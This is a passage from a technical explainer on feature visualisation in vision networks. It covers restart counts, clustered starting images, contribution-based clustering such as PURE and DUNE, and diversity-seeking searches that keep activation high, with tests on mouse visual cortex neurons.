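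As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of restarts for individual neurons of a vision transformer. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) visualised neurons of the transformer ViT-B/16 without comparing restarts. They report that optimisation becomes harder as models grow, especially for large transformers. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer maximised class neurons of the transformer ViT-L-32 with two standard methods and used the same network to classify the images. It assigned only 17% of the images from a Fourier parameterisation and 25% of those from MACO to the intended class. The target neuron may still have been strongly active in the other images, as with the fruit images for "grocery store". Even so, restarts on such a network will probably produce many doubtful images that need examining.

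### How many runs are enough

If a basin receives a share P of the starts, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − P)ⁿ. Nine runs miss a basin with 10% of the starts with probability 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. To see the basin at least once with 95% probability, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − P)

runs, which is 29 for a 10% basin and 299 for a 1% basin. For small basins, 3/P is a good approximation.

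By the same formula, if nine runs all produce the same image, other basins may together still hold up to 28% of the starts. If they held more, the probability of at least one run producing a different image would have been above 95%. The table gives this limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all in agreement | Chance of having missed a 10% basin | Largest share of starts that other basins may hold (95% confidence) |
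|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 29 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 59 | 0.002 | 5% |
| 299 | below 0.001 | 1% |

A single run that disagrees weakens the conclusion considerably. If eight of nine runs agree, other basins may still hold up to 43% of the starts. Erhan and colleagues wrote that most starts agreed but didn't give a count.

If the eight kinds of image, or facets, for CaffeNet's "grocery store" neuron each received an equal share of random starts, nine runs would find between five and six of them on average, and a 95% chance of finding all eight would require 38 runs. Unequal shares would require more runs. A facet that received only 1% of the starts would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of being found.

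When the runs disagree, you can use the groups with only one run to estimate how much is still missing. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard tool for estimating unseen species, divides the number of these groups by the total number of runs. If 30 runs give groups of 18, 9, 1, 1 and 1, about 3/30 = 10% of starts lead to images not yet seen. This figure is rough with so few runs, but it is a better basis for deciding whether to continue than the impression that the images have begun to repeat.

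Computing time limits how many restarts are practical. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds per image for MACO. At that speed, nine runs take about four minutes and 299 take about two hours. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, 299 runs each would take 80 to 97 days if the computer made one image at a time. Bladon and Bent stopped at five restarts per region because of their computing budget.

These figures assume independent starts. Nine runs from slightly altered copies of one noise image don't count as nine.

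### Miscounted images and false agreement

Counting shifted copies of a pattern separately is the easiest way to overstate the number of distinct images. If a pattern of stripes repeats every eight pixels, moving it by four pixels swaps light and dark. The two images are further apart in pixel distance than either is from unrelated noise of the same contrast. For a channel objective, where position hardly matters, the researcher can compare one image with every shift of the other and use the smallest distance. If a single neuron at one position responds strongly to both copies, that is a real invariance and belongs in the report as one pattern with a range of positions.

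Fine texture causes similar trouble. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour in their image for the face region, the activation rose from 0.339 to 0.343 and a high-frequency pattern appeared over the face. Choosing the run with the highest activation would favour the noisier picture. If the texture differs from run to run, pixel distance may also separate images that show the same face. Blurring the images before grouping them helps, unless the neuron responds to fine texture, which can be checked by measuring its activation on the blurred image.

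Identical images from random restarts are easier to misread than varied ones. Nine identical images don't prove that a neuron has one preferred input, although people sometimes treat them as proof. The ring unit, for example, gives identical images from a thousand starts but responds strongly to every phase. A shared prior or a narrow distribution of starts can also make the images identical.

Comparing the images with those for other neurons reveals some of these cases. Görgün and colleagues compared images for five dog breeds in a two-dimensional map of a late layer's activations. Real photographs formed five clusters, while the images from the Fourier method for all five breeds fell on a single point, away from every photograph. Such maps distort distances, but if images for different neurons are this similar, agreement among restarts for one neuron is weak evidence about that neuron.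 Bladon and Bent found a milder case in visual areas V1 and V2, where they could not always tell which area an image belonged to. Restarts support a claim about a neuron only if their images resemble one another more than they resemble those for neighbouring neurons.

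## Starting gradient ascent from clusters of real images

Random noise seldom falls into a small basin, so a researcher who suspects that a neuron has several facets can instead start gradient ascent near each one, using photographs that activate the neuron as a rough guide. Nguyen and colleagues built multifaceted feature visualisation on this idea in 2016. The method sorts the photographs into groups and averages some from each group. It then runs ordinary activation maximisation from each average, with total variation and random shifts as the image prior.

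Nguyen and his co-authors expected that if gradient ascent started from an image with the colours and layout of one facet, the whole picture would move towards that facet instead of mixing several.

### The procedure and the reason for each step

The network was CaffeNet, which ends in three fully connected layers called fc6, fc7 and fc8. The first two have 4,096 neurons each, and fc8 contains the 1,000 class neurons. For a class neuron, the procedure is as follows:

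1. Collect the training photographs of the class, about 1,300 of them.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record its fc7 code, the list of 4,096 activations in that layer. Pixel values would group photographs by brightness and position, whereas photographs with similar fc7 codes look alike to the class neurons, which receive only this code.
3. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most. This discards minor variation and makes the next step faster.
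4. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that places the photographs on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. The map tends to show compact groups, and a person can inspect it.
5. Divide the map into k = 10 clusters by k-means. This algorithm assigns every photograph to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the average position of its photographs, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.
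6. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Run gradient ascent on the class neuron from each of the ten averages.

Averaging the 15 photographs keeps what they all share, such as a blue sky, at full strength and weakens everything else. An object that appears in only one photograph keeps a fifteenth of its contrast, and variation that is unrelated from one photograph to the next shrinks to 1/√15, or about 26%, of its usual size. Nguyen and his co-authors also tried 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and judged 15 to work best. Ten clusters from 1,300 photographs have a mean size of 130, so averaging 200 photographs would usually require mixing clusters.

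Hidden neurons have no class, so for each one they took the 1,000 photographs that activated it most, out of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. Smaller selections of 25 to 150 photographs gave no visible improvement. They took the codes from the neuron's own layer instead of fc7. In a convolutional layer, the code was the list of all channels' activations at one position (384 numbers in the third layer).

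### Class neurons and hidden neurons

For class neurons, different starting points led to clearly different images. Images for the "bell pepper" neuron showed a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. Those for the cinema neuron showed rows of seats facing a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. The eight "grocery store" images came from the same procedure.

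Images for hidden neurons in the convolutional layers also tended to stay close to their starting points. For many neurons in fc6 and fc7, however, gradient ascent produced similar images even when the clusters contained different kinds of photographs. The fc6 neuron that seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver also had human faces, bells and trucks among its 1,000 photographs, but starting from the average of the faces or of the vehicles still gave something like a turtle with goggles. Another fc6 neuron always produced a yellow dog merged with a bathtub.

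Nguyen and his co-authors tried to prevent this by penalising movement away from the starting image's fc7 code, but the penalty brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. They also mapped which pixels of the photographs activated the turtle neuron. The maps highlighted outlines of heads, wheels and a bell as well as of divers and turtles, so the neuron may just detect a round shape like a pair of goggles. In that case, the single synthesised image would show what the neuron detects more accurately than the varied photographs do.

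### Whether clustered starts still give few distinct images

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists starting from clusters of real images among several techniques for increasing diversity, and says they have all had only "limited success". This seems too harsh for the class neurons in the 2016 paper, at least if success means producing distinct images at all, but it seems fair for many neurons in fc6 and fc7.

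It is harder to say how often the method succeeds, because the authors chose many of the published examples by hand to show variety, usually four facets per neuron, and compared images by eye. They didn't count how many of the ten images for a typical neuron were distinct. They did publish all ten images for "bell pepper", and they describe six of these as different kinds of picture. Starting from a cluster of stuffed peppers did not produce a stuffed pepper.

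Clustering cannot help if the neuron has only one basin, as with the ring unit. If the photographs contain stripes of every phase, k-means with k = 10 might divide them into ten arcs of 36° each, but all ten runs would still end at the same image. The photographs in each cluster, printed with their activations, show more of such a neuron's range than the optimized images do.

### How much of the image comes from the start

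Differences between the finished images can come from the neuron or from the starting images, and the two contributions have to be separated. Nguyen and colleagues blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started gradient ascent from each blend. The result usually showed only one of the two facets, as we would expect if each facet had its own basin of attraction.

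The borders between basins were irregular, however. In a series for the "fishing reel" neuron, gradient ascent from the blends nearest a picture of a fisherman against water and sky produced a close-up of a reel. The fisherman appeared only from the third image in the series. Starting from photographs of cut-open or stuffed peppers produced whole peppers, perhaps because whole peppers are more common and have a larger basin, or because the network never learned to associate stuffing with the class.

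The averages seem to pass on mainly colour and layout. For the "milk can" neuron, an average with a blurry brown surface developed into a can standing on a table, and the can was smaller than the outline in the average. Nguyen and his co-authors suggest that the average starts the search near realistic images and gives it a rough composition to fill in. The average may also contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, and gradient ascent may recover one or several of them. They regard the question as open.

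Features that gradient ascent adds are therefore better evidence of what activates a neuron than features it leaves in place. In the "fishing reel" series, starting images that contained a fish ended with more fish and no reels, so fish apparently raise the reel neuron's activation. A brown table that was already in the starting image shows at most that brown tables don't greatly lower the activation.

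### Swapping starts between neurons

A direct check is to start gradient ascent for one neuron from another neuron's clusters, using two neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as "bell pepper" and the cinema class. This involves running each neuron from its own ten cluster averages and the other neuron's ten, 40 runs in total, and recording the activation of every starting image and every finished image.

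If the pepper neuron turns cinema starts into the same six kinds of pepper picture as its own clusters did, the neuron determines the result and its own clusters were unnecessary. If all the cinema starts give whole red peppers, the neuron's own clusters were useful because they reached basins that unrelated starts miss. If the peppers appear in dark rooms with rows of lights, the background comes from the start, so differences between backgrounds in the original set are no evidence of separate facets. If the pictures remain cinemas and the activation stays low, the runs have got stuck or the prior is too strong.

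With more neurons, the comparison can be numerical, using a separate network to measure distances between finished images, as for restarts. If images from the same start for different neurons are closer on average than images for the same neuron from different starts, the start affects the result more than the neuron does. Ten neurons with ten averages each require 1,000 runs, or six to eight hours at MACO's speed.

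The closest published evidence concerns the "ostrich" neuron. At least 950 of the 1,000 validation photographs that activate this neuron most are not labeled ostrich, because the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and some clusters contained no ostriches. Gradient ascent still produced ostriches when it started from the average of a cluster of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. This suggests that the neuron determines the object even when the starting image is made from photographs of other things. The test is weaker than a swap, because those photographs were already among the ones that activated the ostrich neuron most.

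### How clustering can hide or invent facets

The user has to set k by hand. If k is too small, several facets share a cluster and their average blends them. A k that is too large splits one facet across several clusters, so the finished images repeat. K-means also returns k clusters when there are no groups, as with the arcs of the ring. Nguyen and his co-authors say that finding the true number of facets automatically is an open problem, and they warn that the largest cluster may be large only because it has no clear shape. A sensible precaution is to repeat the procedure with k = 5, 10 and 20 and count the distinct finished images each time. If the count stops rising as k grows, a larger k is unlikely to help.

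The t-SNE map can mislead too. It keeps neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances or densities, and it can split a continuous cloud of photographs into separate islands. These islands may change with the random seed and the neighbourhood size. A researcher can instead run k-means directly on the 50 PCA values and use the map only for display. Photographs that stay together under both k-means and t-SNE, and across several seeds, are more likely to form a real group.

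Rare facets are easily lost. A facet that makes up 1% of 1,300 photographs has 13 members, fewer than the 15 that go into each average. Even if k-means put all 13 in their own cluster, the average would include two photographs from outside it. More often, k-means will assign the 13 to a larger cluster, too far from its centre to be included in the average. Averaging only the members of a small cluster avoids the need for outside photographs, and a larger k may help separate rare facets from larger clusters.

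Clustering can also miss a facet if the code doesn't distinguish it from another. For example, stripes of opposite phase have the same code if the layer contains only perfect complex cells. A cluster then includes stripes of every phase, and their light and dark areas largely cancel in the average.

### Clustering by what drives the neuron

A code for the whole photograph also records differences that don't affect the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations change when an aeroplane or a boat appears in the picture, but this neuron doesn't respond to either. Clusters based on those activations may separate boats from aeroplanes and suggest two facets that don't exist. This could also explain some of the bell pepper clusters, which differ mainly in background.

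PURE clusters the photographs by what made the neuron fire. For neuron k, the contribution of unit i in the layer below is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

that is, the activation of unit i multiplied by the rate at which the neuron's activation rises with it. A unit that fires strongly for boats contributes nothing if the neuron ignores that unit. Dreyer's group computed these contributions for the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. They then divided the images into two clusters by k-means. One neuron separated into lipstick and boars.

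Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods by cropping each photograph to the part relevant to the neuron and measuring distances between the crops with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Contributions separated the crops better than activations did, and this held with three, four or five clusters too. CLIP distances are only a substitute for human judgement, and the researchers call for tests with people.

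PURE shows photographs and does not synthesise images. It calls each cluster a "virtual" neuron, but a cluster has no activation of its own for gradient ascent to maximise. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation and builds units that have their own activations. It also clusters contributions, scaled to equal length so that only their pattern counts. Instead of k-means, it uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and determines their number from the data. Each cluster becomes a subunit with a share of the neuron's incoming weights. If one group of subunits clearly dominates an incoming connection, that group receives the whole weight. Otherwise, all subunits share the weight equally. The subunits' values add up exactly to the original neuron's value before the nonlinearity.

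In the vision transformer DINOv2, the average similarity score among a unit's top images was 36 for the original neurons and 65 for the subunits. A panel of three vision-language models ranked DUNE second among twelve sets of units, behind an older matrix factorisation that reproduces the network's activations much less accurately.

Gradient ascent could maximise each DUNE subunit from noise instead of from a photograph, which would remove the doubt about what the starting image contributes. But the original neuron's activation would need checking too, because subunits can be negative. If one reaches 10 while another falls to −9, the neuron is only at 1. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated points out of every cluster, which may exclude rare facets. These methods separate images by the units they activate, so two facets that activate the same units stay in the same group.

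Clusters can also guide the search in ways other than providing a starting image. VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes an image until the distribution of its activations in earlier layers matches that of a set of reference photographs. It combines the references into one average target, so using references from several facets could blend those facets, while using references from a single cluster should keep them separate. Görgün and colleagues also experimented with cluster-based selection.

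*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a similar method for text. It samples passages from several high percentiles of a feature's activation, clusters them by meaning and has a language model label each cluster. Sampling images from several high percentiles would also make image clusters depend less on an arbitrary cut-off such as the top 1,000.

### Steering the gradient instead of the start

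A researcher can also look for facets by changing the gradient and leaving the start random. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, did this before multifaceted feature visualisation existed. In an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, the gradient for a class neuron passes backwards through the fully connected layers:

∂a/∂x = w m₇ W₇ m₆ W₆ m₅ ∂p/∂x.

Here p is the output of the last convolutional stage, and W₆, W₇ and w are the weights of fc6, fc7 and the class neuron. Each m is a mask of ones and zeros that lets the gradient through some units and blocks it at others. Normally the current image determines the masks, because only active units pass the gradient on, but Wei's group set them by hand.

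Masks that let only part of the image change showed which features neurons respond to in different positions. The "monastery" neuron produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, while the "terrier" neuron produced dog heads everywhere. In another test, the researchers switched off random halves of fc6 and fc7, using two such masks with two random starts each. Changing the mask altered the object's style, such as its pose or species, more than changing the start did. Nguyen and colleagues later counted this as the first method for showing several facets, but noted that it had shown only two per class neuron and had no systematic way to find the rest.

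Two features of the method weaken it as evidence. The masked gradient is computed on a thinned network, so the finished image has to be run through the complete network to see whether the real neuron responds. The image prior also favoured small patches similar to those in a database, and for class neurons Wei and colleagues filled that database from photographs of the same class. Some of the colour and texture may therefore come from the photographs.

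Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, needed a way to choose the facet in advance. They studied CLIP, where one neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic drawings and to the written word "spider". Their faceted feature visualisation begins with a collection of images on a theme, such as faces, text or architecture. A linear classifier learns to tell these images from ordinary photographs by the activations of a lower layer, and its weights w then enter the objective:

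f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

The function g gives the lower layer's activations for image x, and f computes the neuron's activation from them. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the expression in brackets lists the lower units' contributions, which are what PURE groups into clusters. The added term is large when units typical of the theme also activate the neuron.

Adding wᵀg(x) alone would reward the theme whether or not it affected the neuron. Suppose two lower units both have activation 2 and weight 1 in the classifier, but the neuron's gradient is 1 with respect to the first and 0 with respect to the second. Then wᵀg(x) is 2 + 2 = 4, half of which comes from a unit that doesn't affect the neuron, while the term with contributions is 2. Goh and colleagues report that using contributions produced far better images.

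The theme images need not activate the neuron, so this method can test for a facet that no cluster of top photographs contains. But the researcher has to think of the theme, and the added term may produce a face for a neuron that has little to do with faces. Reporting f(g(x)) separately shows whether the neuron responds strongly to the result. Running the same theme on unrelated neurons shows how much of the face comes from the classifier.

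## Searching for different images that keep the activation high

Clusters and themes depend on having suitable photographs. A search can also look for variety directly by keeping the activation high while moving away from an image that strongly activates the neuron, or while pushing several images apart. On the ring unit, for example, a search that allows a small drop in activation can find all the phases that restarts miss.

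### The directions in which activation falls most slowly

Berkes and Wiskott (2006) worked out a local version for model neurons whose activation is a quadratic function of the pixels. In *Analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, they write this function as

y(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c,

where the matrix H describes how pairs of pixels act together, f holds a weight for each pixel and c is a constant. Their method first finds the image x* with the highest activation at a fixed norm ρ, and then looks for the changes to x* that reduce the activation least.

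At the maximum, the slope is zero in every direction that keeps the norm fixed, so the second derivative determines how fast the activation falls. Let w be a direction of length 1 at right angles to x*, and let g be the gradient at x*. Along a path that leaves x* in direction w and stays on the sphere of images with norm ρ, the second derivative is

wᵀHw − ‖g‖/ρ.

The second term comes from the curvature of the sphere and is the same for every w, so the activation falls most slowly in the directions with the largest wᵀHw. They are the eigenvectors of H restricted to the directions perpendicular to x*, sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

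A perfect complex cell has activation p² + q². If images have norm 1, one of its best images has p = 1 and q = 0, and the gradient there has length 2. In the direction of the second filter, the formula gives 2 − 2 = 0. The activation stays constant along that path around the sphere, which passes through every phase of the stripes. In a direction that affects neither filter, the formula gives 0 − 2 = −2. A simple cell with activation p has the same best image, but its H is zero and the formula gives −1 in every direction. The second derivatives therefore distinguish the two cells, which activation maximisation cannot do.

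Le, Ngiam and colleagues (*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2010) extended the method to other networks by calculating the second derivatives numerically at the best image. They tried it on a one-layer network trained on small greyscale photographs, in which each unit receives a 10 × 10 pixel patch. One unit's best image was a patch of stripes. Its five slowest directions shifted, rotated or rescaled the patch, while the fastest turned the edges of the stripes in opposite directions, which suggests that this unit needs parallel edges. Some units with random weights also had striped best images, but their slow directions usually didn't correspond to any one kind of change.

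Le and colleagues say their result is valid in a local neighbourhood of the best image, which is a serious limitation. In the earlier example with two facets, an image is a single number z with activation 1 − (z² − 1)². Around the facet at z = 1, the second-order approximation is 1 − 4(z − 1)². At z = −1 this gives an activation of −15, but the true value is 1, so we can't tell from the second derivatives at one facet that the other exists.

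In many later networks, a neuron's activation is computed using only linear steps, max-pooling and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. The activation is then linear within each small region of image space, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula gives the same value, −‖g‖/ρ, for every direction. A researcher would have to compare activations over larger steps instead. H also grows quickly with image size, from 10,000 entries for a 10 × 10 patch to about 23 billion for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, so for large images only methods that avoid writing out the whole matrix are practical.

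### Pushing a batch of images apart

Cadena and colleagues avoid the dependence on one maximum by optimising several images together. The batch x₁, …, xₙ starts as white noise, and gradient ascent maximises

L = Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the minimum is over all pairs of different images in the batch.

The first sum is the total activation. The second is an image prior, in which P(x) is the likelihood of image x according to PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Cadena's group set α to 0.0005 after inspecting trial images. The last part is the diversity term, in which d is the straight-line distance between the two images' activations in the convolutional layer just before the neuron's own, when both are run through the neuron's network.

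All the images have the same norm, which is half the average norm of natural patches of that size. Without such a limit, the search could increase the distances between images just by raising the contrast.

The diversity term uses the smallest distance in the batch because the average can be high even when the batch contains duplicates. Suppose six images are stripes whose phases lie on a circle. If the phases are evenly spaced, six of the 15 pairs are 60° apart, six are 120° apart and three are 180° apart, so the average is 1,620°/15 = 108°. If three images share one phase and the other three share the opposite phase, six pairs are 0° apart and nine are 180° apart, so the average is again 108°. The smallest distance is 60° in the even set but 0° in the set with duplicates. Maximising the average does not favour the even set, and if the neuron responded slightly more to two opposite phases,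 the search would favour duplicates.

Cadena and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two opposite groups maximise the average distance, and that even spacing has a lower average for more than four images. This isn't right for six phases on a circle. The two arrangements have the same average distance when it is measured as an angle. When it is measured as a straight line across a circle of radius 1, even spacing has the higher average, 1.49 against 1.20. Maximising the smallest distance is still the better choice, because that distance drops to zero as soon as two images coincide.

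At each step, the diversity term pushes apart only the two closest images. Another pair then becomes the closest, and over many steps the whole batch spreads out.

### Choosing how much activation to give up

With λ = 0, the batch is an ordinary set of restarts. With a very large λ, the images differ greatly but may no longer activate the neuron. Cadena and colleagues ran the search with 11 values of λ, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. For each neuron, they kept the largest λ at which the batch's average activation stayed above a threshold. The threshold was 80% of the maximum for their model of a complex cell and 90% for units in VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

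They chose these floors by looking at how activation changed with distance. In the model cell, the images spread out with little loss of activation until they covered all the phases, which all give more than 80% of the maximum. Beyond that point, the images could move further apart only by including ones that the cell responds to weakly. For a simple cell, the activation started to drop much earlier.

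An activation floor also distinguishes the two ring-shaped units that gave identical sets of unfinished runs. The nearly invariant unit has activation 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ, and the selective unit has activation 0.1 + 0.1 cos φ. The table shows how far apart six images can be under a floor of 80%.

| Unit and rule | Largest possible gap between neighbouring images | Activation of the weakest image |
|---|---|---|
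| Nearly invariant, average at least 80% | 60° | about 80% |
| Selective, average at least 80% | 32° | 59% |
| Selective, every image at least 80% | 21° | 80% |

The six images for the nearly invariant unit cover the whole ring, while those for the selective unit stay on one side of it. In the second row, strong images in the middle of the set make up for weak ones at the ends, so the set meets the floor on average activation despite the weak images. Someone using this method should apply the floor to each image, or at least print each activation.

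The sweep adds to the cost. Eleven values of λ with six images each mean optimising 66 images to get a set of six.

### What the batches showed in trained networks

Without the diversity term, four of six images for the model complex cell ended at the best patch. At λ = 2, the images were evenly spread over the phases. At λ = 10, some images activated the cell poorly.

Cadena and colleagues then applied the search to the early and middle layers of VGG-19. In the layer conv3_1, which has 256 channels, the smallest distance at the chosen λ was at least twice the smallest distance at λ = 0 for every unit, and up to 100 times as large for some, while the average activation fell by no more than 10%. If two restarts produce almost the same image, the distance at λ = 0 is close to zero, and even a modest final distance is many times larger. A 100-fold rise may therefore reflect the similarity of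 the restarts more than the variety of the final set.

The images suggested two kinds of invariance. One unit in conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the lines' position or rotation. Another responded only when the lower half of its patch contained a circular shape, but the shape's colour and size could vary. To measure the first kind, Cadena's group synthesised a texture twice as large as the unit's patch, so that crops from anywhere in it activated the unit as strongly as possible. They then divided the crops' average activation by the batch's. A ratio near 1 means that position hardly affects the unit's activation.

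For the second kind, they averaged every pair of the six images, restored the norm and measured the activation again. For units like the circle detector, the activation stayed high for these 15 blends. For units like the grid detector, blending ruined the pattern and the activation dropped. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, especially in the conv3 layers.

ResNet-50 and VGG-19 learned different features from the same photographs. Cadena and colleagues examined ResNet-50's layers up to the fourth block and found far fewer units that tolerated shifts of a texture than in VGG-19, although blends of the batch images still activated ResNet-50's units strongly. They also report less diversity on average in ResNet-50, but that comparison is weaker because the two networks' activations may be on different scales. The texture measure avoids this problem because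 it is a ratio of activations within one unit.

These networks date from 2014 and 2015, and later work on such batches has mostly focused on models of the visual cortex. It is still unclear how well the search would work for a class neuron in a current transformer. The 2018 experiments used small patches, and full-sized photographs can differ from each other in many more ways.

### A diversity term based on texture

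*Feature Visualization* had proposed a simpler diversity term a year earlier, which borrows a description of texture from artistic style transfer. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix G from the activations in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y.

The entry Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j are active in the same places. The diversity term is then

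C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices written out as lists. The search maximises C together with the activation.

Summing over positions discards a pattern's location. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. An image that activates channel 1 on the left and one that activates it on the right have the same Gram matrix, so their similarity is 1. If the second image activates channel 2 instead, the similarity is 0. If one image activates both channels at the same position and the other activates them at different positions, the similarity is about 0.71. The term therefore rewards new textures and new combinations of features, but not simple changes of layout. This suits the channel objective, which changes little when a pattern moves.

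With this term, a neuron in the layer mixed4a of the classifier GoogLeNet produced four visibly different curved patterns, and one in mixed5a produced several types of ball. *Feature Visualization* also warns that the pressure to differ can introduce details unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes, and can make images differ in unnatural ways. The ball images did not separate neatly into the categories a person might want, such as footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

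A researcher can easily check whether an eye in one image of the set matters to the neuron by covering it with the surrounding texture and measuring the activation again. If the activation hardly changes, the eye is there only because it made that image different from the others. The diversity term also sums over all pairs, so two near-duplicates can remain if both differ enough from the rest. It sets no minimum activation unless the researcher adds one.

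### What counts as different

The choice of distance measure can change what the images suggest about a neuron. For a complex cell, the texture term would barely distinguish stripes that differ only in phase, so it would do little to make the images vary in phase. The distance between activations in the preceding layer does distinguish them if that layer contains phase-sensitive units. Someone who sees only the finished images could conclude that the cell prefers one phase in the first case and responds to all phases in the second.

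This is the main objection to searches for diverse images, and an activation floor answers part of it. Any image that passes the floor activates the neuron strongly, regardless of how the search measured distance. A poor distance measure can therefore make the search miss a facet, but it can't make the search accept an image that the neuron responds to only weakly.

Even with the floor, a search can find images that differ only in ways that don't affect the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is A₁ + A₂, the sum of two units in the preceding layer, and a third unit A₃ has no effect on it. Images that give the three units activations of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) both give the neuron an activation of 2, and they are 5 apart. Images that give (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) also produce an activation of 2, but are only about 2.8 apart. A search that maximises distance therefore selects the first pair,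 which differs only in A₃, over the second, which shows that either A₁ or A₂ alone is enough to activate the neuron. The search could instead measure the distance between the units' contributions to the neuron, as PURE does for clustering. The first pair would then be 0 apart and the second pair still about 2.8 apart.

Cadena and colleagues also tested whether the network's structure alone could explain the variety of images. If it could, the variety would be little evidence of what training had produced. They repeated the search on a network with the layout of VGG-19 but random weights. All 256 units in the trained layer gained more distance for a given loss of activation than the units with random weights did.

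This makes it unlikely that the diversity term alone produces the variety. But the comparison is flawed because Cadena's group scaled the distances in both networks to equal 1 at λ = 0. If restarts on the random network already ended at quite different images, there would be less room for a relative increase, even if its units tolerated as much variety. It would be fairer to divide by the typical distance between natural patches in the same layer. The control also can't show that the neuron responds to what differs between the images, since training may have made it insensitive to many of its inputs. Le's group found messy slow directions in random units, which is consistent with Cadena's result and doesn't depend on the restarts.

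One check is to run the search twice, with two unrelated distance measures, and compare the resulting sets of images. A kind of variation that appears in both sets is less likely to be an artifact of either measure.

### Tests on living neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. On the first day, they recorded from thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained four networks to predict each neuron's response and used the average prediction to synthesise 20 images per neuron. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons. They called the images diverse exciting inputs in an earlier version of the work and varied exciting inputs in the 2026 paper.

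Their search minimises

L = (1/n) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i and r* is the predicted response to the single best image. An image below 85% of the best response incurs a penalty. Above 85%, extra activation brings no benefit, so the search can use all its freedom to increase the distance. Ding and colleagues kept the largest λ at which even the weakest of the 20 images stayed above 85%, which avoids the problem with averages. They measured d in pixels, within the area that the neuron responds to.

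In 500 neurons from eight mice, selected mainly because their images were varied, the sets produced on average 75% of the response to the best image. This is somewhat less than the predicted 85%, but still a strong result for images generated overnight with a network. In a closer test of 149 neurons, Ding's group showed each image 20 times, and 18.4% of 1,490 images fell measurably below 85%. Some of the others may also have fallen short, because neurons' responses are noisy and the test can miss real differences. From an analysis of statistical power, the group estimated that the typical response to an individual image was 64% to 73%.

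Their control images give the clearest evidence that the distance measure alone does not explain the result. For each neuron, they made 20 images by changing the best image in random directions, and selected 20 natural patches that resembled it. All of these were closer to the best image in pixel distance than any of the varied images were. Yet the randomly changed images produced only 55% of the response that the varied images did, and the natural patches only 63%. The search had found particular directions in which an image can change a lot with little loss of response.

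For 97 neurons, Ding and colleagues then replaced the pixel distance with a measure of how differently the whole recorded population would respond to two images. In separate runs, they changed the starting images, the predictive network and the method of synthesis. The new sets were about as diverse as the original sets, and they resembled the original sets for the same neuron much more than they resembled sets for other neurons. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because 20 copies of a neuron's best image would probably show it too. But together with the similar diversity, it suggests that the results don't depend heavily on one measure.

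The mice could also see the differences. A simple classifier identified which of two varied images an animal was seeing from the activity of the recorded neurons, with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Photographs would have been a poor substitute for the synthesised images. Only 0.006% of 41 million natural patches reached the 85% level in the model, and 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such patches. These patches looked like the synthesised images but varied less.

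Many of the sets shared an unexpected structure, in which one part of the image stayed fixed while the other contained shifting pieces of a texture. Ding's group tested this by building new images that combined the fixed part of each neuron's best image with random crops from a synthesised texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, whereas crops of texture over the whole area produced only 31%. A diversity search is most convincing when it leads to a rule like this, which researchers can test on images the search didn't produce.

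### From separate images to a continuous family

Six or 20 images leave gaps, and it isn't always clear how to fill them. Averaging two patches of stripes with opposite phases, pixel by pixel, gives a flat grey patch that doesn't activate the cell. The images in between that activate it strongly lie on a curve connecting the two patches.

*Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri et al., 2022) trains a small network to generate the whole curve of images. The network takes a pixel's position and a number z and outputs that pixel's brightness, so each value of z gives a complete image, and the image changes gradually as z does. Baroni and colleagues call this family an invariance manifold, meaning a smooth set of images to which the neuron responds almost equally.

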